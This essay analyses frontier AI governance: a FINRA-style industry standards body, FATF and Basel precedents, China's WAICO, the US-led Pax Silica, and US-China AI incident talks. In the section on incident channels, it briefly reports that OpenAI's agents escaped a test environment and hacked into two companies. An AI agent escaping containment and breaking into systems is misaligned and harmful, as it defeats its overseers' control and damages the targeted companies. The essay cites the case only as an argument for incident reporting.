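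A frontier AI standards body should be affordable. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer is paid about $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year. That is about half a per cent of what Anthropic alone would spend on computing in a year at its latest rate. Avoiding a conflict of interest is harder, because the regulated companies would be paying. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define what "safe" means.

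Thomas, who had proposed a self-regulator for AI in April, would rely on the board's make-up instead. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. For AI, he wants a similar majority of independents, industry members elected jointly by the companies, and a levy on computing providers so that no single developer controls the budget. Thomas also argues that rivals will want one another inspected, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. That seems right for rules that affect the companies unequally, but they would all want to keep the rules as a whole light.

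FINRA's record is mixed. It has fined and expelled many brokers, but a committee of its board found in 2009 that its examiners had missed warning signs of the frauds run by Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff. Those examiners at least had the right to demand records, which a voluntary AI body would lack.

### The law behind FINRA

Federal law requires nearly every American broker who deals with the public to join FINRA. FINRA is a private non-profit company, but it can fine its members or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. Thomas accepts that an AI body with the same powers would need a statute making membership compulsory. He suggests that, in the meantime, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement, and that federal agencies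 buy only from companies that follow its standards.

A statute might not settle the matter. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without the government appointment that the Constitution requires (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). This is an advocate's position in a pending case, and FINRA is still operating. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI self-regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous release within hours could run into the same limit, so the supervising agency would need to be able to act at once.

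Google lists several other precedents, some of which fit badly. Membership in the American Medical Association is voluntary, and state boards license doctors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 because self-regulation by accountants had failed to prevent the Enron scandal.

The best of Google's examples is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the power grid. Utilities followed them voluntarily for decades. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated the standards. Two years later Congress made the standards enforceable under the supervision of a federal agency, and most Canadian provinces enforce them too. So a private body can write rules that two countries apply under their own laws. But this happened only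 after a major blackout, and the utilities already shared one physical grid, which gave each of them a direct interest in its neighbours' conduct.

### From a White House draft to a private body

For a few weeks in July, the American government seemed likely to adopt the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would have let Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking, help set the standards alongside the AI companies. Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government control, Fortune (2026) reported.

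Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create the body. The order had stalled by late August because it lacked support within the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead anyway. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents,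 and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not specify what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

President Trump chose an even lighter arrangement. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. Its commitments cover internal controls and independent audits, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes them as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord could give the Standards Authority some work, since someone has to decide what an independent audit involves and who is qualified to conduct one. But it does not oblige anyone to use the Authority, which appears to have still been a plan at the start of December.

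Without government power, the Authority avoids most of the constitutional objection to FINRA but lacks the force of law that makes FINRA effective. It also has a problem under competition law, because if three rivals agree not to release a certain kind of model, a court may treat the agreement as a safety measure or as a conspiracy to restrict supply. Thomas therefore wants Congress to write an exemption.

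Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI does need guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them". Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute because it competes with those companies, but companies have used American standards bodies against competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with recruits to vote against plastic conduit, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that acting through a private body did not make them immune from competition law. The Authority could reduce the risk of such misuse by admitting smaller developers and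 publishing its drafts, as ISO and IEEE do in different ways.

### Ties to ISO and to other governments

The reported plans for the Authority include no formal tie to ISO, IEC or any foreign government. But Google's June paper suggested that a FARO could draw on standards from ISO and the American National Standards Institute, and that other governments could sign reciprocity agreements under which a model that passed in the United States would automatically pass in their countries.

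Reciprocity would spare developers from repeating the same tests. Governments already accept one another's results for aircraft and medicines, but only after satisfying themselves that the other country's regulator is competent and independent. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments from the start. The EU's AI Act also makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and a private American certificate could not replace that enforcement.

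The Authority's texts would also carry little weight in trade law, because a body limited to three American companies would not meet the WTO committee's openness principle. The companies could submit a finished text to ISO and IEC under the fast-track procedure that IEEE's Wi-Fi security standard went through in 2006. That would be a good way to make a private test method international, though national bodies would want evidence that it works outside the companies that wrote it.

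Governments have meanwhile started parallel efforts. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. The day before, OpenAI had asked the United States to lead a coalition on global standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). In October, Britain's AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on practices that might later inform formal standards, though it does not intend to make the practices compulsory. The institute could supply the Authority with methods and some independent expertise if the companies asked.

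### How the Financial Action Task Force made a club's rules nearly universal

Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as models. In both cases, a small group wrote rules that most of the world then adopted, though the two bodies achieved this by different means.

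The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, including China, which joined in 2007. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, mostly through nine regional bodies. The recommendations work through a cycle of inspection and publicity:

1. Officials from other countries read the laws and statistics of the country under review, and then visit for about two weeks to interview regulators, police and banks.
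2. They grade it twice. One set of grades covers whether its laws match each recommendation. The other covers 11 results, such as whether the country actually convicts money launderers and confiscates their money.
3. The members discuss the draft report in a plenary meeting and publish it.
4. A country with poor grades normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with deadlines.
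5. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks its members to take measures against them. In recent years these have been North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Most of the pressure comes from banks, which have to do more checks and run a greater risk of a fine when they handle money from a listed country. An International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because countries are often listed when they have other problems, but the threat is large enough to influence a finance ministry. Listing is not limited to poor or hostile states. Iceland was on the grey list for a year from 2019 and changed its laws to get off it.

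### How Basel capital rules bind

The Basel Committee was created at the end of 1974, before the G7 existed, by the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a different set of rich countries. They acted after the German bank Herstatt failed with foreign exchange payments outstanding. Brookings makes a common error in stating that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee did write a new set of rules, Basel III, in response to that crisis, but it was the G20 that endorsed them.

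The date matters to the precedent because it shows that the summit got results by using an existing body of officials who knew one another and supervised banks at home, rather than by inventing a standards body in an emergency.

The best-known Basel rule, from 1988, requires

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8 per cent

where capital is roughly the money that shareholders would lose before depositors do. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million in mortgages, which count at 50 per cent because they are relatively safe, and $100 million to companies, which count in full. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 million, so it needs $12 million of capital. Basel III kept this ratio but demanded better-quality capital and added further buffers.

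The committee's decisions have no legal force. Each member writes them into its own law, in the EU through a regulation and in the United States through rules from the banking agencies. National supervisors can then enforce the rules by restricting a bank's dividends or closing it. Many countries outside the committee have also copied the rules, partly because foreign investors and the IMF look for them.

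National law also gives each member room to depart from the text. In 2014 the committee's reviewers found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept its main exceptions. It has since postponed the Basel rules on trading risks more than once, because American regulators had not adopted their version and European banks feared a disadvantage. Frontier AI companies make the same argument against acting before their competitors.

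### Compliance on paper

A country can pass a law to get off a list and then barely apply it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that most still did poorly on results. The FATF was unusually candid in publishing this finding about its own standards, and it could do so only because assessors grade results separately from laws.

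Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested one of the rules for *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. Under the FATF's recommendations, the firms should have asked for proper identification. Nearly half of those that replied did not, and 22 per cent asked for no documents. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse on average than firms in well-known tax havens. The havens had been under pressure from the FATF's lists for years, which suggests that such pressure works and that the FATF's leading members had faced little of it.

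Banks have found ways to comply on paper too. Since 2004 the Basel rules have let large banks calculate risk weights with their own statistical models. In 2013 the committee gave banks the same hypothetical loans to assess and found that their choices could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points. The committee's answer, which it agreed in 2017, was a floor:

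risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5 per cent of the standard figure

If the bank in the example above calculated risk-weighted assets of only $90 million with its own model, it would need $7.2 million of capital without the floor, instead of $12 million. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to about $109 million and its required capital to $8.7 million.

An AI standards body could copy this quite closely. Developers should run their own tests because they know their models best, but the body could also require every frontier model to take a common test, and go by whichever result is more worrying. The Hiroshima reports cover companies' written procedures but not what auditors find when they try the safeguards, and the body should grade the two separately.

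### The cost to poorer countries

Poor countries bear a heavier burden from club standards and have less say in them. A small African state has a seat in its regional anti-money-laundering body but not in the FATF plenary that writes the recommendations. The state has to train investigators and supervisors whom it may need more urgently elsewhere. Banks may also withdraw from whole countries or types of customer because checking them costs more than they bring in. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of Dahabshiil, the largest money-transfer company serving Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad.

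The FATF replies that its rules tell banks to judge customers case by case, so a bank that drops a whole category is misapplying them. That is correct, but the fines banks face make this behaviour predictable. The FATF responded more practically in October 2024, when it decided to focus listing on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. The least developed countries are now usually not listed unless they pose a significant risk, and they first get up to two years to improve. The FATF's defenders add that corruption and stolen public money do great harm in poor countries, and that listed countries do get off the list. South Africa and Nigeria left the grey list in October 2025 after completing their action plans.

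Critics make a similar complaint about Basel rules. To reassure investors, mainly, regulators in some low-income countries have adopted complex rules designed for global banks, although their own banks do little more than take deposits and make loans. Critics also fear that higher capital requirements reduce lending to small companies. In 2019 the Financial Stability Board found no lasting general effect on such lending, but it studied mostly its members' economies, which are larger. The Basel Committee now tells countries with simple banking systems that they may use simpler rules, and many would have done better to start with those.

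### Could access to models replace the pressure from banks?

The FATF's list hurts because banks act on it. An AI body would need some equivalent, and Lehane's remarks at Évian point to one: access to frontier models, for countries that adopt the standards. Access to the American market could play the same part for companies. In the earlier formula for safety standards, this adds a term:

s × h + m > c

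where m is the profit that a developer would lose if it could not sell without passing the test. In the earlier example the developer was $5 million worse off for running a $10 million test, so any m above $5 million would be enough to change its mind. For a company with large American sales, m would be far bigger than that.

It would be much smaller for a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models and earns little in the United States. Thomas would therefore require American businesses that run such models to use only those that a federal supervisor had cleared. A private Authority could not impose that rule or any other condition of sale. It would depend on customers and insurers choosing to demand its certificate, and few of them will know at first whether the certificate means much.

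Using access to models to pressure countries is riskier. Banks in dozens of countries apply the FATF's lists, which its members agree on, whereas the US government alone controls access to the leading American models and used that control without warning in June. Other G7 members may accept common tests but refuse to let the US decide alone who has failed them. They could ask for the FATF's procedure, with assessors from several countries, a published report, and time to correct faults before anyone loses access.

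## China's new AI organisation, American refusal and the US-China talks

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), five weeks after American export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier and will host it. The United States rejects global governance of AI and has formed its own group of countries focused on chip supply. But in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

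### What the founding agreement provides

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at an AI conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Tanner and colleagues note that President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Governments signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

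The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, an office that represents European standards bodies in China, lists 37 members. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but both figures are closer to 40 per cent. More than two-fifths of the members' combined population lives in China.

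Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. At least two-thirds of the members must attend a Council meeting. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 29 founders ratified, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes could carry a decision. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two countries could form a quorum and decide everything between them. (Magliveras puts the necessary votes at 13 and one, which is too low in both cases.)

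Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes, including a separate class for the poorest. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. An AI developer could help fund the body that coordinates rules on its products. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and members may leave with a year's notice.

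WAICO's functions include aligning "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". It must also train officials, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage open-source development. These are powers to coordinate, and Magliveras describes no power to inspect companies and no procedure for drafting a standard, though the Council could set up a working group to draft one. Magliveras thinks WAICO's guidelines might eventually bind members.

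WAICO is outside the UN system, but the agreement asks it to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". Like the UN's AI panel and dialogue, it is limited to civilian AI. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, develop technical standards and reinforce the UN's central role, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. His attendance gave China some of the UN's prestige, although the UN gained no control over WAICO.

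### Why countries joined or stayed out

Most of WAICO's founders have no frontier AI developer, and China offers them practical help. Xi promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO's appeal lies in such capabilities. She adds that American policy changes so quickly that China may look like the more predictable partner. The June export controls made that argument easier for Beijing to make. But she thinks WAICO has so far mostly brought together projects that China was already running with individual countries.

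Joining WAICO also commits a government to very little. For *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) talked to African officials at the UN meetings in Geneva in July. Cameroon, a founding member, is testing a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania joined soon after the signing. The head of its technology commission said America "leads the pack" and China was "just catching up", and he is building a system that local start-ups can use with models from either country. Kenya is both a founding member of WAICO and the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes.

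Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out that no major Western democracy signed. India is also missing from SESEC's list. Political concerns explain the West's absence more convincingly than Magliveras's suggestion that the EU has no interest because it already has its own AI law. That law would not stop the EU from joining a body with so few powers. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, told CEIAS that WAICO could make China's approach to AI, including state control of information, seem normal, and that its members could then promote this approach in more influential forums. A Western government that joined would help China claim worldwide support.

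### The American case against global governance

In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. President Trump again opposed global regulation at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

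American officials argue that international rules would slow AI and the economic growth they expect from it. They also present the issue as one of freedom. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser who spoke for the United States at the UN dialogue in July, stressed adoption, growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

Another reason is distrust of the forums themselves. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct from bodies such as the UN and ITU. It also objected to Chinese companies' influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's offers to poorer countries start as partnerships but lead to dependency and "substandard Chinese technical standards".

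The complaint about influence has some basis. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted. But China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving that all the major car-making powers supported, so Chinese leadership does not necessarily produce a bad text. The Action Plan proposed that American officials respond by arguing harder inside the standards bodies, which requires them to attend. At ITU's AI summit in July, Capelouto found a very large Chinese delegation and none of the leaders of America's frontier developers.

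The fear of regulation makes more sense as a worry about what the new institutions might lead to than about what they can do now, since neither the UN dialogue nor WAICO can make binding rules. Magliveras, who wants global regulation, hopes the UN would build on any rules WAICO produced, which is roughly the sequence Washington wants to prevent.

The administration does cooperate with other governments when it can choose the partners or the subject. It has stayed in the network of AI safety institutes, and in June the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth. It objects most to forums where every state has a vote and it can be heavily outvoted, as it was in February over the UN panel's members.

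### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, and Taiwan has endorsed the principles separately.

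China is not a member of Pax Silica, which is largely meant to reduce its members' dependence on China. Chinese commentators describe the result as a contest between two models. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO's open membership with American export controls and small exclusive groups. Some countries work with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

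Pax Silica is mainly about trade and investment, but one of its projects could produce a technical standard. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs. It will start as a trial with Panama's ports. If other members adopt the system, they will have to agree on a common way to identify a shipment of chips. An inspectorate counting the world's advanced chips would need similar records, though China would have little reason to trust a register it had no part in designing.

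### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September, and both governments published statements as Xi returned home. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as a single page, "light on details". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American fact sheet. The last row of the table covers the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

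| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents (September) | A channel between the two governments | A communication mechanism | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting by November | A dialogue on AI in November | Who takes part and what they are to produce |
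| Military crises (September) | Faster work on crisis communications | A memorandum that the two sides will sign | Whether it covers AI |
| Human control (November) | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | What involvement means and how anyone would check it |

Under the reported terms, neither government assigned work to a technical group. They did not ask a standards body to define an incident, or their own measurement agencies to develop a common test.

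Even the subject of the talks is uncertain. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term has no accepted technical definition, so a dialogue named after it could cover every chatbot or only systems more capable than today's. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" without listing any. The article is a weak source for such a large claim, and the phrase could refer to little more than the understanding on military decisions.

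The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The understanding changes very little if it counts a sailor who switched the gun on an hour earlier as involved, and neither navy is likely to comply if a person must approve each shot. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

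#### What an incident channel would need

Berkowitz mentions a comparison between the new channel and the Cold War hotline. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, they attached a technical annex that specified the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link, the number of teleprinters each side would supply to the other, and the encryption method. The line was in service by the end of August.

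For AI, setting up the physical link is easier than agreeing on which events the two governments should report. The case of OpenAI's agents, which escaped a test environment and hacked into two companies, shows the difficulty. A rule that covers every break-in by an AI agent could fill the channel with minor reports, but one limited to deaths or damage to power grids could let a government keep quiet about a warning sign like this one.

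Nuclear accident reporting offers a better model than the hotline. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and lists the information it must give. Experts introduced the seven-level scale for rating an accident's severity in 1990, which made reports easier to compare. Washington and Beijing could work in the same order, first agreeing to report a few unmistakable cases and later asking specialists to draw up a scale.

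A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A country that reports an AI incident may also reveal a weakness in its own systems. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair reading of the September plans. But the United States tightened its controls on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and a dispute over chips could easily interrupt the contacts.

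### Will technical standards split too?

The diplomatic split is already visible in the membership of WAICO and Pax Silica. Standards work has not split so far, and China and the United States both still have leading roles in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

The voting rules give each side a reason to stay in ISO and IEC. Just over a quarter of the votes can block a draft, so if 60 votes are counted, 16 are enough. WAICO's members could supply those votes if they agreed on a position beforehand, and so could the United States and its allies. But to pass a draft, either side would need two-thirds of the participating members, and neither can rely on that many. A government that left could no longer help block drafts and would leave the drafting to its rival.

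Bloc voting would be harder than this arithmetic suggests, because governments do not control every national standards body and several of WAICO's poorer members have no full vote in ISO. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. It is too early to tell, since WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote.

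Standards could also diverge without a vote. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents. If a ministry builds its services on a free Chinese model, it also adopts that model's safety training, its refusal behaviour and the testing tools its developer supplies. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. A country without its own testers might not notice such weaknesses. She adds that WAICO could help if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

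Some kinds of standard are more likely to split than others. Companies in both countries want their agents and software to connect to each other, so they gain nothing from incompatible protocols. Vocabulary and management standards are general enough for both governments to accept. Pass marks are much more likely to diverge. Asia Society observes that Chinese regulators focus on whether AI output breaks the state's content rules. Laboratories in Beijing and Washington could use the same standard to measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests but have different lists of what is forbidden, so a model could pass in one country and fail in the other.

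The next split is therefore more likely to come in conformity assessment. China and the United States might each accept certificates only from their own laboratories, or require such certificates for government contracts. A bank in Nairobi that used an American model for fraud detection and a Chinese one for customer service would then need two sets of test reports, even if both cited the same ISO document. China's experience with WAPI, its Wi-Fi security standard, also shows that a country can lose an international vote and still resist the winning standard at home for years.

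### Should two countries settle it first?

The first argument for a deal between Washington and Beijing is that their countries could cause the most serious accidents. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's figures that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A limit on frontier training that both accepted would therefore cover most of the activity that worries people, whereas one agreed by every other country without them would cover very little.

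There is also a precedent for two powers drafting an agreement first and other countries then negotiating changes. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The two countries left the safeguards article blank because they could not yet agree on it. Over the following months they agreed on the article, and countries without nuclear weapons won stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Without the superpowers' drafts, there would probably have been no treaty.

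Asia Society thinks that proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Xi may be more receptive than the regulators to proposals about human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the APEC meeting he urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

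The objection to a US-China agreement is that other countries would have to live with the result. Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". If an American or Chinese AI agent shut down hospitals in Brazil, the two governments could discuss it over their new channel, but as far as has been reported, neither would be obliged to tell Brazil. The two governments, both trying to win the AI race, might also agree on rules that keep other countries' developers out.

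A purely bilateral deal would have practical gaps too. The most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands, so a count of chips would need records from both. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, anyone in any country can run it. An understanding between two leaders may also not outlast their time in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

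The argument for starting with two countries is stronger, provided they submit a draft to everyone else, as the superpowers did in 1967. A standard form for reporting incidents would be a sensible first draft. Washington and Beijing could agree on its contents, publish it, and propose it through their national bodies in SC 42, where other countries could amend it. They could do this before governments meet in New York in May 2027, and neither would have to accept global governance or reveal how its best models work. The form would have to include a duty to warn any country that an incident affects, because other governments have little reason to adopt a reporting system that only the two largest AI powers can read.
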